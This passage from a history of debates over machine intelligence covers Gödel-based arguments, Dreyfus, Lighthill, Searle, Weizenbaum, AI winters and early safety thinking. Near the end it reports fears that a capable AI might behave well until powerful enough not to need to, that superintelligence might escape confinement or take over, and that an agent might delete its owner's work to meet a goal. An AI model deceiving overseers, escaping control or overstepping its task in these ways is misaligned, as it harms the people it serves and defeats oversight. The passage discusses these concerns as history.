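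Lucas replied that he wasn't claiming superiority. He agreed that machines outdo people in some ways and that the question they can't answer is trivial. He only wanted to show that minds and machines differ, and he was right that a single difference is enough. If a person could find the Gödel sentence of every machine proposed as a copy of his mind, and know it to be true, then none of them would be a copy. But Turing was still right that nobody had proved people free of such limits.

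### Who knows that F is consistent?

The fourth step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, a person has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Nagel and Newman in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

The system F in Lucas's argument is supposed to match everything a human mind can prove. Most mathematicians would say they know that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) points out that F might be as complex as the brain, and that there is no reason to think anyone shown such a system could tell whether it was consistent. If people are machines of this kind, they should be able to prove that their Gödel sentence is true if they are consistent, but unable to prove that they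 are consistent, and as far as anyone can tell, this is the case.

Lucas knew that his argument required the mind to be consistent, and he argued that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency. He wrote that people reject contradictions when they notice them, and must assume that they are consistent if they are to think at all. They can also resolve to remove any contradiction that turns up. However, a resolution to remove contradictions is not evidence that none remain. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which was part of common-sense thinking, even among people who were careful about contradictions, until it turned out to be inconsistent.

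Putnam had also suggested to Lucas in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas agreed that everyone is sometimes inconsistent, but compared this to a machine's occasional malfunctions. He argued that a truly inconsistent system proves every statement, while people are not willing to say just anything. He added that a machine that made mistakes and corrected them would still be subject to Gödel's results.

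That last claim needs more argument. Imagine a simple machine that states that every computer program will run for ever, and withdraws the statement for any program it finds has stopped. The statements it never withdraws are exactly the truths of the form "this program never stops", and no consistent formal system proves all of these. Gödel sentences can take this form, since G(F) is true just when a search through F's proofs for a contradiction never ends. However, the machine also states many falsehoods, and nobody can tell in general which of its statements are final. Mathematicians also publish results and sometimes retract them, so it isn't obvious that a list of theorems is the right model for them either.

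### A machine that does not know which machine it is

In his 1967 reply to Lucas, Benacerraf imagined a machine called Maud and asked what Lucas could do with her Gödel sentence that she couldn't. Lucas cannot derive it from Maud's axioms either. He might convince himself of it by an informal argument, but Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent Maud from being convinced by the same argument, as long as she doesn't count it as one of her proofs. Lucas therefore seems to use "prove" in a strict sense for the machine and a looser one for himself. Benacerraf also thought the game with the mechanist was unfair because the mechanist, being human, may be able to design only fairly simple machines. Lucas could beat all of those without being able to beat every possible machine.

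Benacerraf then rebuilt the argument as carefully as he could. He took everything that he could prove, together with its logical consequences, and derived a contradiction from three assumptions about some machine W:

- He can prove that W contains basic arithmetic.
- He can prove that everything W proves is among the things he can prove or their consequences.
- W can prove everything that he can.

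At least one of these must be false, but Gödel's theorems do not determine which. Lucas rejected the third. A machine might also match everything Benacerraf can prove without his being able to establish the first two facts about it, perhaps because its program is too complicated for him to work out. Benacerraf concluded that if he was a machine, he could not find out which one, and so could not obey Socrates' instruction to know himself.

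Gödel had come to a similar conclusion in a 1951 lecture, which remained unpublished for decades. Suppose that some machine's formal system F proves exactly the theorems that an ideal human mathematician could ever prove, with no limit on time or memory. All of these theorems are true, so F is consistent, and its Gödel sentence is a truth that F cannot prove. But then the ideal mathematician cannot prove it either. So either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve, or both. Gödel described the unsolvable problems as diophantine, meaning that they concern whole-number solutions to equations.

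Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and hoped somebody would prove it one day, but he didn't think he had. He wrote that if the mind is equivalent to a machine, it is one that "is unable to completely understand its own functioning". Lucas's conclusion requires ruling out the unsolvable problems, and it is hard to see why anyone should. Some of these equations would be far too long for a person to read, and nothing about human beings suggests they could solve every one, even with unlimited time.

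Koellner examines whether a better argument could close the gap. He sets up a formal theory of truth, machine provability and what an ideal mind can prove, with assumptions very favorable to Lucas's side. For example, the ideal mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Gödel's either-or conclusion can be rigorously proved in this theory, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the claim that the mind surpasses every machine cannot. Anyone who wants to prove Lucas's conclusion therefore needs new assumptions, not just a cleverer argument.

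### Penrose's versions

Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) contained what he later called the "bare" argument. Penrose (1996) explains that it starts from mathematicians' own view of their work, in which they are not carrying out a procedure beyond their understanding. They accept a proof because they understand why each step is valid, so they ought to be able to inspect their own methods. If those methods amounted to a computer program, mathematicians could see that the program was sound, meaning that it proved only truths. They would then know that its Gödel sentence was true, although the program could not prove it.

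In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) Penrose divided the argument into two parts. In the first, he concludes that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truth. Chalmers accepts this, and so could Benacerraf, because people might still use a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. The second part is meant to rule out that possibility.

Penrose argued there that people could recognise F's axioms as true and its rules as valid, since otherwise they would be relying on rules they found dubious. Chalmers answered that a program simulating a whole brain would take in a statement, run a huge calculation and produce "yes" or "no". It would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the original program. A mathematician can understand every step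 of a proof without understanding the brain processes that produced it.

Penrose replied that natural selection could hardly have produced a sound procedure too complicated for people to check, because our ancestors never needed advanced set theory. He thought it more plausible that evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help his case unless no computer can have understanding, and for that he relied on the Gödel argument itself.

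Penrose also did not think that AI researchers could build such a procedure without being able to check it. He argued that even if learning made a robot unimaginably complicated, its builders could work out its formal system from the methods they had used to train it. But knowing how a machine learned is different from knowing that what it learned is correct. Samuel knew the learning rule of his checkers program, and still had to watch it play to find out where it went wrong.

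*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument, and Penrose complained that almost all his critics had missed it. Suppose that a mathematician considers the hypothesis "I am F", where F includes every method of proof open to people. She trusts those methods, so on this hypothesis F is sound. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" added as an axiom. If the hypothesis is true, F′ is sound too, so she can infer that its Gödel sentence, G(F′), is true. But F′ should be able to prove everything she can infer from the hypothesis, and it cannot prove G(F′). Penrose concludes that she is not F. Unlike the earlier argument, this one does not require her to inspect F and check that it is consistent.

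Chalmers found no quick refutation, and took the argument much more seriously than the earlier ones. He eventually decided that its flaw was the assumption that the mathematician can be certain she is consistent. Using an idea suggested by Daryl McCullough, he considered a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". If she believes S, she can tell that she believes it, and so she believes a contradiction. If she is consistent, she therefore does not believe S, which makes S true. But if she is also certain that she is consistent, she can follow this reasoning and come to believe S, and then she contradicts herself. Complete certainty about her own consistency leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a computer, so a contradiction derived using that certainty is not evidence that she isn't one.

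Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if the argument covers only statements of the form "this computation never stops". Chalmers's sentence is about belief and does not have this form. Penrose gave the example of an imaginary, non-computational system that asserts a statement of this form exactly when the statement is true. Such a system can believe in its own soundness without contradiction. That is correct, but Penrose had defined the system so that it could not be wrong, and nothing guarantees that human mathematicians are always right.

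He also insisted that his argument concerned what mathematicians could establish in principle, and that ordinary errors did not matter because mathematicians can correct them. This makes the argument less relevant to actual people. Penrose acknowledged that real mathematicians might conceivably be computers even if their ideal is beyond computation, but asked how mere computers could approximate such an ideal. Yet programs can partly do this. For example, many programs can determine whether other programs will stop in a great many cases, although none can do so in every case.

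The logician Solomon Feferman shared Penrose's conclusion but criticised his argument. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, Feferman calls a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but says that Penrose's argument does nothing to support that view. He found several technical errors in Penrose's book, including a confusion between two kinds of consistency, which Penrose admitted and corrected in later printings. Feferman did not think these errors alone undermined the argument. He objected more to Penrose's account of how people come to trust a formal system. Penrose thought they see that its axioms are true of some mathematical reality, but logicians can also show that one system is consistent if another, which they have better reason to accept, is consistent. This gives them grounds for trusting particular systems, but not a general ability to recognise consistency.

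Feferman's own doubts about computers came from watching how mathematicians work. They find proofs through "heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration", and can check the result mechanically only afterwards. This claim about how people discover proofs doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

### The turn to physics

Lucas welcomed his conclusion as a defence of free will, since it meant that science did not require people to be "determined automata". Penrose instead drew a conclusion about physics. He had been close to believing in strong AI until he attended a course on logic at Cambridge in 1952–53, and he remained committed to explaining the mind scientifically. He reasoned that if the brain obeys the laws of physics and mathematical understanding is not computable, then some physical law must be impossible to simulate on a computer. He expected to find that law in a future theory connecting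 quantum mechanics with the physics of large objects. He and Stuart Hameroff proposed that the brain uses it in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and they defended the proposal against the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy, in his review *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), summarised Penrose's position as "artificial minds cannot be constructed without new physics". Penrose conceded that nobody had discovered this physics. Without the argument from Gödel, there is little reason to expect it to be non-computable. Chalmers adds that quantum processes in microtubules would not explain consciousness either, because it is just as puzzling why they should produce experience as why computations should.

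### What a sound argument would leave open

If all these replies fail and Lucas was right, he showed that a mind is not a consistent machine that follows fixed rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, it would then be impossible even in principle to build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people. This is true only in a narrow sense, because Lucas accepted that machines might one day simulate any particular piece of intelligent behaviour and outperform people in nearly every respect. The only limit on each machine would be one statement in arithmetic that it could not prove but another machine could.

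Lucas even allowed that people might build a mind. If a very complicated system of valves and relays began to act intelligently in ways nobody could predict from its parts, he would say that its makers had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act". Whether Lucas would call the system a machine has no bearing on what it might do.

Penrose did predict a practical limit. One chapter of his book includes a conversation with a robot mathematician, and he wrote in 1996 that no computer-controlled robot could really manage such "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". He expected sensitive questioning to expose any computer's lack of understanding. Language models now hold conversations of this kind. His prediction also did not follow from Gödel's theorem, which concerns what a consistent system can prove rather than how well it can converse.

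The theorem sets no fixed limit on the mathematics that machines can do, since a machine can always move to a stronger formal system, as mathematicians do. In 2026 AI systems found proofs of new mathematical results, and computers checked them. The checking programs work within formal systems that have Gödel sentences, which did not prevent them from checking these proofs.

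## 1965 to 1999: skill, understanding and the collapse of early optimism

Whereas Lucas had argued about every possible machine, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), examined the programs that AI researchers had written. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through Stuart to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led there. The result was *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). In it, Dreyfus argued that AI researchers were repeating the mistake of the alchemists, who had done so well at getting quicksilver out of what looked like dirt that they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

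### What Dreyfus thought programs lacked

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover an important mathematical theorem. Dreyfus later checked the field's progress. The chess program that Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves in October 1960. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that great mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. He found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had striking early success and then stalled. Pattern recognition had no easy early successes and soon stalled too.

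Dreyfus explained the stall by pointing to things that people do and programs did not. A chess player in one of Simon's experiments said he noticed an undefended rook before he worked through possible moves. He had not checked every piece in turn to find it. Dreyfus argued that the rest of the board had affected where the player looked while staying at the edge of his attention. Dreyfus called this fringe consciousness. A program had to examine each possibility explicitly or ignore it.

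People also see what is essential in a problem. A program by Newell, Shaw and Simon planned its proofs in logic by setting aside minor changes to a formula. But the programmers had sorted its twelve rules into eight essential and four inessential ones before it started, so Dreyfus thought the insight was theirs.

Finally, people cope with ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a physicist at a bomb test. Dreyfus borrowed the example "The box was in the pen" from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in machine translation. If a child has been looking for a toy box, the pen is a playpen, and any reader can tell because they know how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

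Behind the field's optimism Dreyfus saw an unproved belief, which he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps. Newell and Simon had compared a program's steps with what a person said while solving the same problem, and reported a match with five exceptions. Dreyfus replied that Galileo would not have announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he divided the belief into four assumptions:

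- The brain works with something like on-off switches (the biological assumption).
- The mind processes pieces of information according to formal rules (the psychological assumption).
- Everything people know how to do can be written down as such rules (the epistemological assumption).
- The world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense on its own (the ontological assumption).

The book also developed an idea that Dreyfus had mentioned in 1965 but not defended, that intelligence depends on having a body. People learn to ride a bicycle or find their way around a room by practice. They can tell what matters in a situation because they have needs and goals, and Dreyfus did not think anybody could turn this into a list of facts.

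His most general argument concerns relevance. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner, and such possibilities are endless. A machine that checked them all would never place a bet, and one that ignored some of them would sometimes lose when a person would have won. This is a problem for a program that works through a list, but people also overlook allergies and lose bets, so a machine would only have to be about as good as they are at guessing what matters.

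Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate it, so he did not claim that physics or logic rules out thinking machines. But he thought such a simulation was impractical, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

### The chess game and the neural networks

AI researchers were furious. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on Dreyfus's treatment of Simon. Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess, so his opponents were delighted when he lost a game in 1967 to Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. He replied, correctly, that he had been describing the programs of 1965. But he had also written that "the boundary may be near", and within two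 years a program had passed the level he described.

In 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It won by what Dreyfus called "counting out", examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had been right that chess programs lacked a human player's sense of where to look, but wrong to think they could not play well without it.

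Neural networks, not brute force, solved translation and pattern recognition. How far their success counts against Dreyfus depends on what he meant when he wrote that progress in these areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Neural networks run on digital computers, so his claim was wrong if taken literally. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, takes Dreyfus to have been criticising digital computers programmed with the rule-based methods of the time, and judges his criticisms of those methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons".

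A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, and training adjusts the strengths until the network's answers fit a large set of examples. Every part of the input can affect the answer slightly, and the network neither searches a list of facts nor follows a rule for which parts are relevant. This is quite close to Dreyfus's description of fringe consciousness. He quoted with approval a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that a computer for recognising patterns might need components with no simple, easily described functions of their own. But he missed that a digital computer could imitate such a machine without anybody first discovering the brain's equations.

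He had considered learning, but thought it could not supply the human abilities because a machine would need them to learn a language. The results count against him here. Language models now interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, found that neural networks outperformed people in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving. AI systems have since proved new theorems.

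Dreyfus saw the importance of neural networks fairly early. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart contrasted a school of AI based on logic and problem solving with one based on statistics and learning, and were more hopeful about the second. But they expected a network to generalise as people do only if it had much of the brain's structure, as well as human needs and a human body. Language models have none of these and learned mainly from text. The brothers' requirement may still hold for some physical skills, but it was much too strict for language.

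### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to help it decide which AI research to fund. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with four commentaries as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He was scathing about the work in between, which he called "building robots". This included most research on general intelligence. He wrote that a general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever".

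The main reason he gave was the combinatorial explosion. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist who wrote one of the commentaries, explained it in terms of paths. If a program has n options at each step and must plan r steps ahead, the number of paths is

n × n × … × n = n<sup>r</sup>

If each step has 30 options, roughly the number of legal moves in a typical chess position, 10 steps produce 30<sup>10</sup>, or about 590 trillion, paths. A computer that checked a million paths a second would need nearly 19 years. With two more steps, it would need about 17,000 years. Faster computers help little, since one a thousand times as fast could look only about two steps further in the same time.

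McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, answered that researchers had recognised the problem from the beginning, and that a heuristic, in their usual sense, was a device for reducing it. Donald Michie of Edinburgh included alpha-beta pruning among the methods he listed in his own commentary. When a chess program using this method finds a reply that makes a move worse than another move it has already examined, it can drop the worse move without looking at the remaining replies. If it happens to examine moves in the best order, it needs to evaluate only about 49 million final positions instead of 590 trillion, and it still chooses the same move as a full search would.

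Pruning of this kind roughly doubles how far ahead a program can look, but the number of positions still grows exponentially. Good judgement about which options to consider reduces the search much more. If a program can identify the only 3 of the 30 options at each step that deserve attention, looking 10 steps ahead gives 3<sup>10</sup> paths, or 59,049. Lighthill thought that such judgement had to come from people. He wrote that in chess programs "the intelligence contribution is human" and the computer supplied speed and reliability. This was a fair description of the programs he saw, though Samuel's checkers program had already learned the weights it used to judge a position.

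Later programs learned the judgement on a much larger scale. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, announced in 2017, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network estimated which moves were promising and who was winning, so the program could search a small number of lines deeply. In other tasks the search largely disappeared. A translation network does not go through every combination of meanings in a sentence, because its training has already shaped how it responds to the words together. The explosion remains for problems where nothing a program can learn would narrow the search, but many problems that people solve are not of this kind.

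Lighthill applied his argument too confidently to language. He admired a program by Terry Winograd that could converse about toy blocks on a table, but predicted that the combinatorial explosion would make it extremely hard to extend to a much wider range of subjects. Sutherland called Lighthill's doubts about large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith". Michie complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers.

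Still, Lighthill never said that AGI was impossible. He reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect such systems in the 20th century, and he refused to speculate about anything later. That view proved correct. McCarthy, by contrast, lost a £250 bet that chess programs would be much better than good amateurs by 1978.

### The Chinese Room

Dreyfus and Lighthill doubted that programs would ever do certain things, but the philosopher John Searle was willing to assume that they could do them all. In his Chinese room argument, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which to him is "just so many meaningless squiggles". A set of rules in English tells him which symbols to pass out in response to those that come in. To the people outside, these are questions and answers, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. But Searle doesn't understand a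 word of Chinese. Since he is doing what a computer does, he concludes that running the right program would not be enough to make a computer understand Chinese.

His target was a view he called strong AI, that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, which, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, uses computers only to simulate thinking, much as meteorologists use them to simulate weather. Searle later set out the argument in steps:

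1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have thoughts that are about something.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to make them about anything.
4. So running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The room is supposed to make the third step obvious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle also meant to refute functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of.

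The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the machine. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, and perhaps the whole system of man, rules and paper understands it although the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that he would know about any understanding in his head. A computer can run one program inside another without the outer program having access to the inner one's data. If Searle's brain ran a second mind in this way, he would not know what it understood. Neither his answer nor the systems reply proves whether such a mind exists.

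The robot reply is that words get their meaning from contact with the world, which the room lacks. If the program were put in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" would have some connection to hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera would just send him more symbols. He could follow the rules for those too, without knowing that some came from a camera or that others moved an arm. He also thought that anyone who made the robot reply had conceded his point, since they were adding something besides a program. That is true, but the concession matters little to people who want to build intelligent machines, because they can add cameras and arms.

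Searle believed that the brain is a machine, and he allowed that people might build an artificial one that could think, provided it had the same causal powers as the brain. So even if his argument is sound, it doesn't prove that AGI is impossible, because AGI is usually defined by ability, and the argument starts by granting the ability. People who now say that language models don't really understand anything often rely on some version of his argument.

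In a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, Searle tried to use the argument against fears about AI. He wrote that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us were "not a real danger", since they would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). He still accepted that people could misuse computers, as Levine notes in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*.

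This is close to what Samuel told Wiener in 1960, and it fails for the same reason. Suppose the Chinese Room manages Wiener's bottle factory. Reports about stock come in and orders go out, all in Chinese, and the rulebook is written to maximize output. The factory will go bankrupt even though nobody in the room knows what a bottle is. If the room controlled a weapons system instead, the consequences would be worse, but they still wouldn't depend on understanding. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, similarly objects that Searle's points "scarcely intersect" with Bostrom's.

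Searle assumed that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. He would have had to give up that assumption to argue that machines without understanding will always be less capable than people, and therefore less dangerous. Whether a machine understands or feels anything matters for other questions, such as whether people can wrong it by switching it off.

### Weizenbaum and what machines ought not to do

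In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum knew how simple the program was, so he was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists proposed using programs like it to treat patients.

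In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum thought that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to ours, because it would never have had a human childhood or a human body. But he set no upper limit on how intelligent a machine might become. His main claim was that nobody ought to hand over certain tasks to a computer, such as judging a court case or treating a psychiatric patient, even if it could do them, because they call for wisdom, or for one person's respect and sympathy for another. McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer, and Weizenbaum considered it obscene even to ask.

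The argument holds whether or not AGI is possible. If it is impossible, people may still give the work of courts or hospitals to machines that cannot do it adequately, and ELIZA showed how easily users overestimate a program. If AGI is possible, the temptation is greater because the machines will be good at the work. Weizenbaum's argument is weaker on which tasks machines should not be given. Some human judges are prejudiced and many patients have no therapist, so refusing to use a machine can also do harm. He needed to show that losing human contact does more harm in each case, but he mostly relied on the reader's sense that it does.

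### Winters and forecasts

A fall in funding and confidence on this scale is known as an AI winter. Lighthill's survey helped cause the British one. According to the overview published with the report, the survey led to a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted almost a decade. By one account that Muehlhauser quotes, the government used the survey as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities.

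In the United States, a government committee found in 1966 that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in prospect, and the government cancelled its machine translation funding. In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky published a book that proved limits on simple neural networks, after which money for network research almost disappeared. The theorems were correct, but they did not cover the larger, layered networks that later succeeded. People drew a broader conclusion from the impossibility proof than it supported, and this held back the method that eventually got around the obstacles Dreyfus and Lighthill had described.

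Historians disagree about how severe AI's slump was in the 1970s. Muehlhauser cites one who regards 1975 to 1985 as boom years because of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from specialists in one narrow subject. A system that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, where the AI researcher Drew McDermott and other senior figures warned that exaggerated expectations could end in disaster. They were proved right by the end of the 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers had collapsed and many companies had found that expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover.

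Muehlhauser read histories of AI and tracked down many of the original predictions to find out whether researchers had really been promising human-level machines all along. He found that the excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have often exaggerated it. In the most notorious forecast, published in *Life* magazine in 1970, Minsky reportedly said that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was full of errors, including calling Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that needed flexibility.

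Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Many had learned from the failure of the early forecasts. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years, and "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". The boom of the 1980s was in useful, narrow products. In a collection of 65 published forecasts, only three dated from between 1971 and 1992. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated from the growth in computing power.

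That collection is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Contractors working with MIRI assembled it, and about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups of people, so they may have missed forecasts by others. Surveys do not fill the gap. In 1972, a year before the supposed turning point, Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. More than half expected adult human-level machines within 50 years, with 27% expecting them within 20 years and 32% in 20 to 50 years, while 42% expected them in more than 50 years. Muehlhauser knew of no other survey of this kind until 2005.

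AI researchers seem to have stopped talking about human-level AI more because of disappointing results than because of philosophical arguments. Muehlhauser notes that they hardly responded to Dreyfus, and often misrepresented him when they did. Funders were reacting to systems that did not work. Most of the researchers who stopped discussing human-level AI had concluded that it was far off and embarrassing to predict, not that it was impossible.

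### What counted as safety

People were already setting aside the question of machine takeover because it seemed remote. In 1963 Shannon considered what people would do if machines became smarter than they were and started to take over. Judging by the machines of the day, he thought this was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened. In *Nature* in 1973, Michie reported a survey that asked about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered the question thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial, but no research programme followed.

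People who worried about computers in these decades mostly worried about existing systems. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Software errors were partly to blame, and the case became a standard lesson for engineers who design safety-critical systems. In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the American missile defence programme. He argued that nobody could trust its software, because it would have to work the first time it was used in a war, and nobody could test it under those conditions beforehand. Wiener had made much the same point about learning machines in 1960, but Parnas's objection applied even to machines without intelligence.

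Computer ethics at the time dealt with privacy, unemployment, military uses, and who was responsible when a program went wrong. Weizenbaum's book was a major influence. The Edinburgh scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins raised a related concern in his commentary on Lighthill's survey. He feared that if automation developed without regard to the study of human thinking, its by-products would "inflict multiple injuries on human society". These concerns were sensible, and most have lasted, but they gave nobody a reason to study how to control a machine more capable than its makers.

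A few people did think about such machines. Good kept revising his forecast, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected intelligent machines to replace people and welcomed them as our descendants, which made control seem less urgent to him. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more worried. In 1993 he predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He doubted that anyone could confine such a machine, because it would think much faster than its keepers.

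The work from this period that most resembled later safety research came from two computer scientists who were not predicting superintelligence. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni asked how to stop a software agent from causing harm while it carried out an instruction. For instance, an agent told to free up disk space should not delete its owner's work to do so. They proposed giving the agent's planning program two more kinds of instruction, one to leave certain things undisturbed and one to put things back as it found them. This dealt with Wiener's problem in a form that programmers could work on, but somebody had to specify in advance what the agent should not disturb, and few researchers took up the approach.

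Meanwhile, a small group of futurists had begun to discuss superintelligence on internet mailing lists such as Extropy Chat. Most were outside academic AI and had no professional reputation to lose by making forecasts. They made 18 of the 65 forecasts in the collection that Muehlhauser studied.

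## 2000 to 2011: a few people plan for AGI and the profession reassures

The period's most quoted figures on whether AGI would ever come are from a poll at AI@50, the 2006 Dartmouth anniversary conference. Of the 123 voters, 41% answered "never", another 41% answered "more than 50 years", and only 23 people expected it sooner.

The poll is poor evidence of what AI researchers believed. The organisers never published the results, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* page could not report how many people took part. Müller and Bostrom later got the numbers from the organisers. Müller, who had been there, recalled an audience of prominent researchers, a few theoreticians and a group of graduate students whom the American military's research agency had paid to attend. MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) suggests that students may have cast many of the votes. The wording mattered too, since far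 fewer people answered "never" to the question about the brain's architecture.

Other audiences gave very different answers. In 2009, 21 people at an AGI conference filled in a survey, and their median estimate for when a machine could do Nobel-level research was 2045. People who go to AGI conferences tend to think AGI is coming, so they were no better a sample. Even the five surviving members of the 1956 summer project disagreed when they spoke at AI@50. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056, Oliver Selfridge did not expect it by then, and Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off.

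### Friendly AI

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI then about 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became MIRI in 2012. According to Burden, the institute first aimed to build advanced AI safely and only later turned to studying the dangers of AI that anyone might build. Yudkowsky has since called most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete.

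Its central idea was Friendly AI. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines this as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to describe the design such a machine would need and warned that its psychology might differ greatly from ours. He proposed giving the machine the main goal of becoming friendlier, so that it would treat its current idea of friendliness as provisional and correct it from experience. He later suggested that a powerful AI should carry out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" wherever different people's wishes would agree, but he did not settle how much agreement that would take.

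By 2010 the institute had a clearer account of the problem. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) feared that a very capable machine might be indifferent to people and use the energy and materials they need to live for something else. They dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction. They also thought that an unsafe machine might behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to.

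Yudkowsky and colleagues proposed guaranteeing what a machine is trying to do, since nobody can guarantee what will happen when it tries. Nobody could have proved that Deep Blue would beat Kasparov, but someone who inspected the program might have confirmed that it searched for winning positions. The guarantee would have to hold even if the machine made a million changes to its own code to improve itself. They hoped that a machine with good goals would help by avoiding changes that damaged those goals, provided it could predict what the changes would do. Similarly, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want to kill people.

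The difficulty was giving an AI the right goals at the start. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought human values were too complicated to write down, and preferred a machine that would learn them by watching and questioning people. They also did not want to fix today's values permanently, since an AI given the values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

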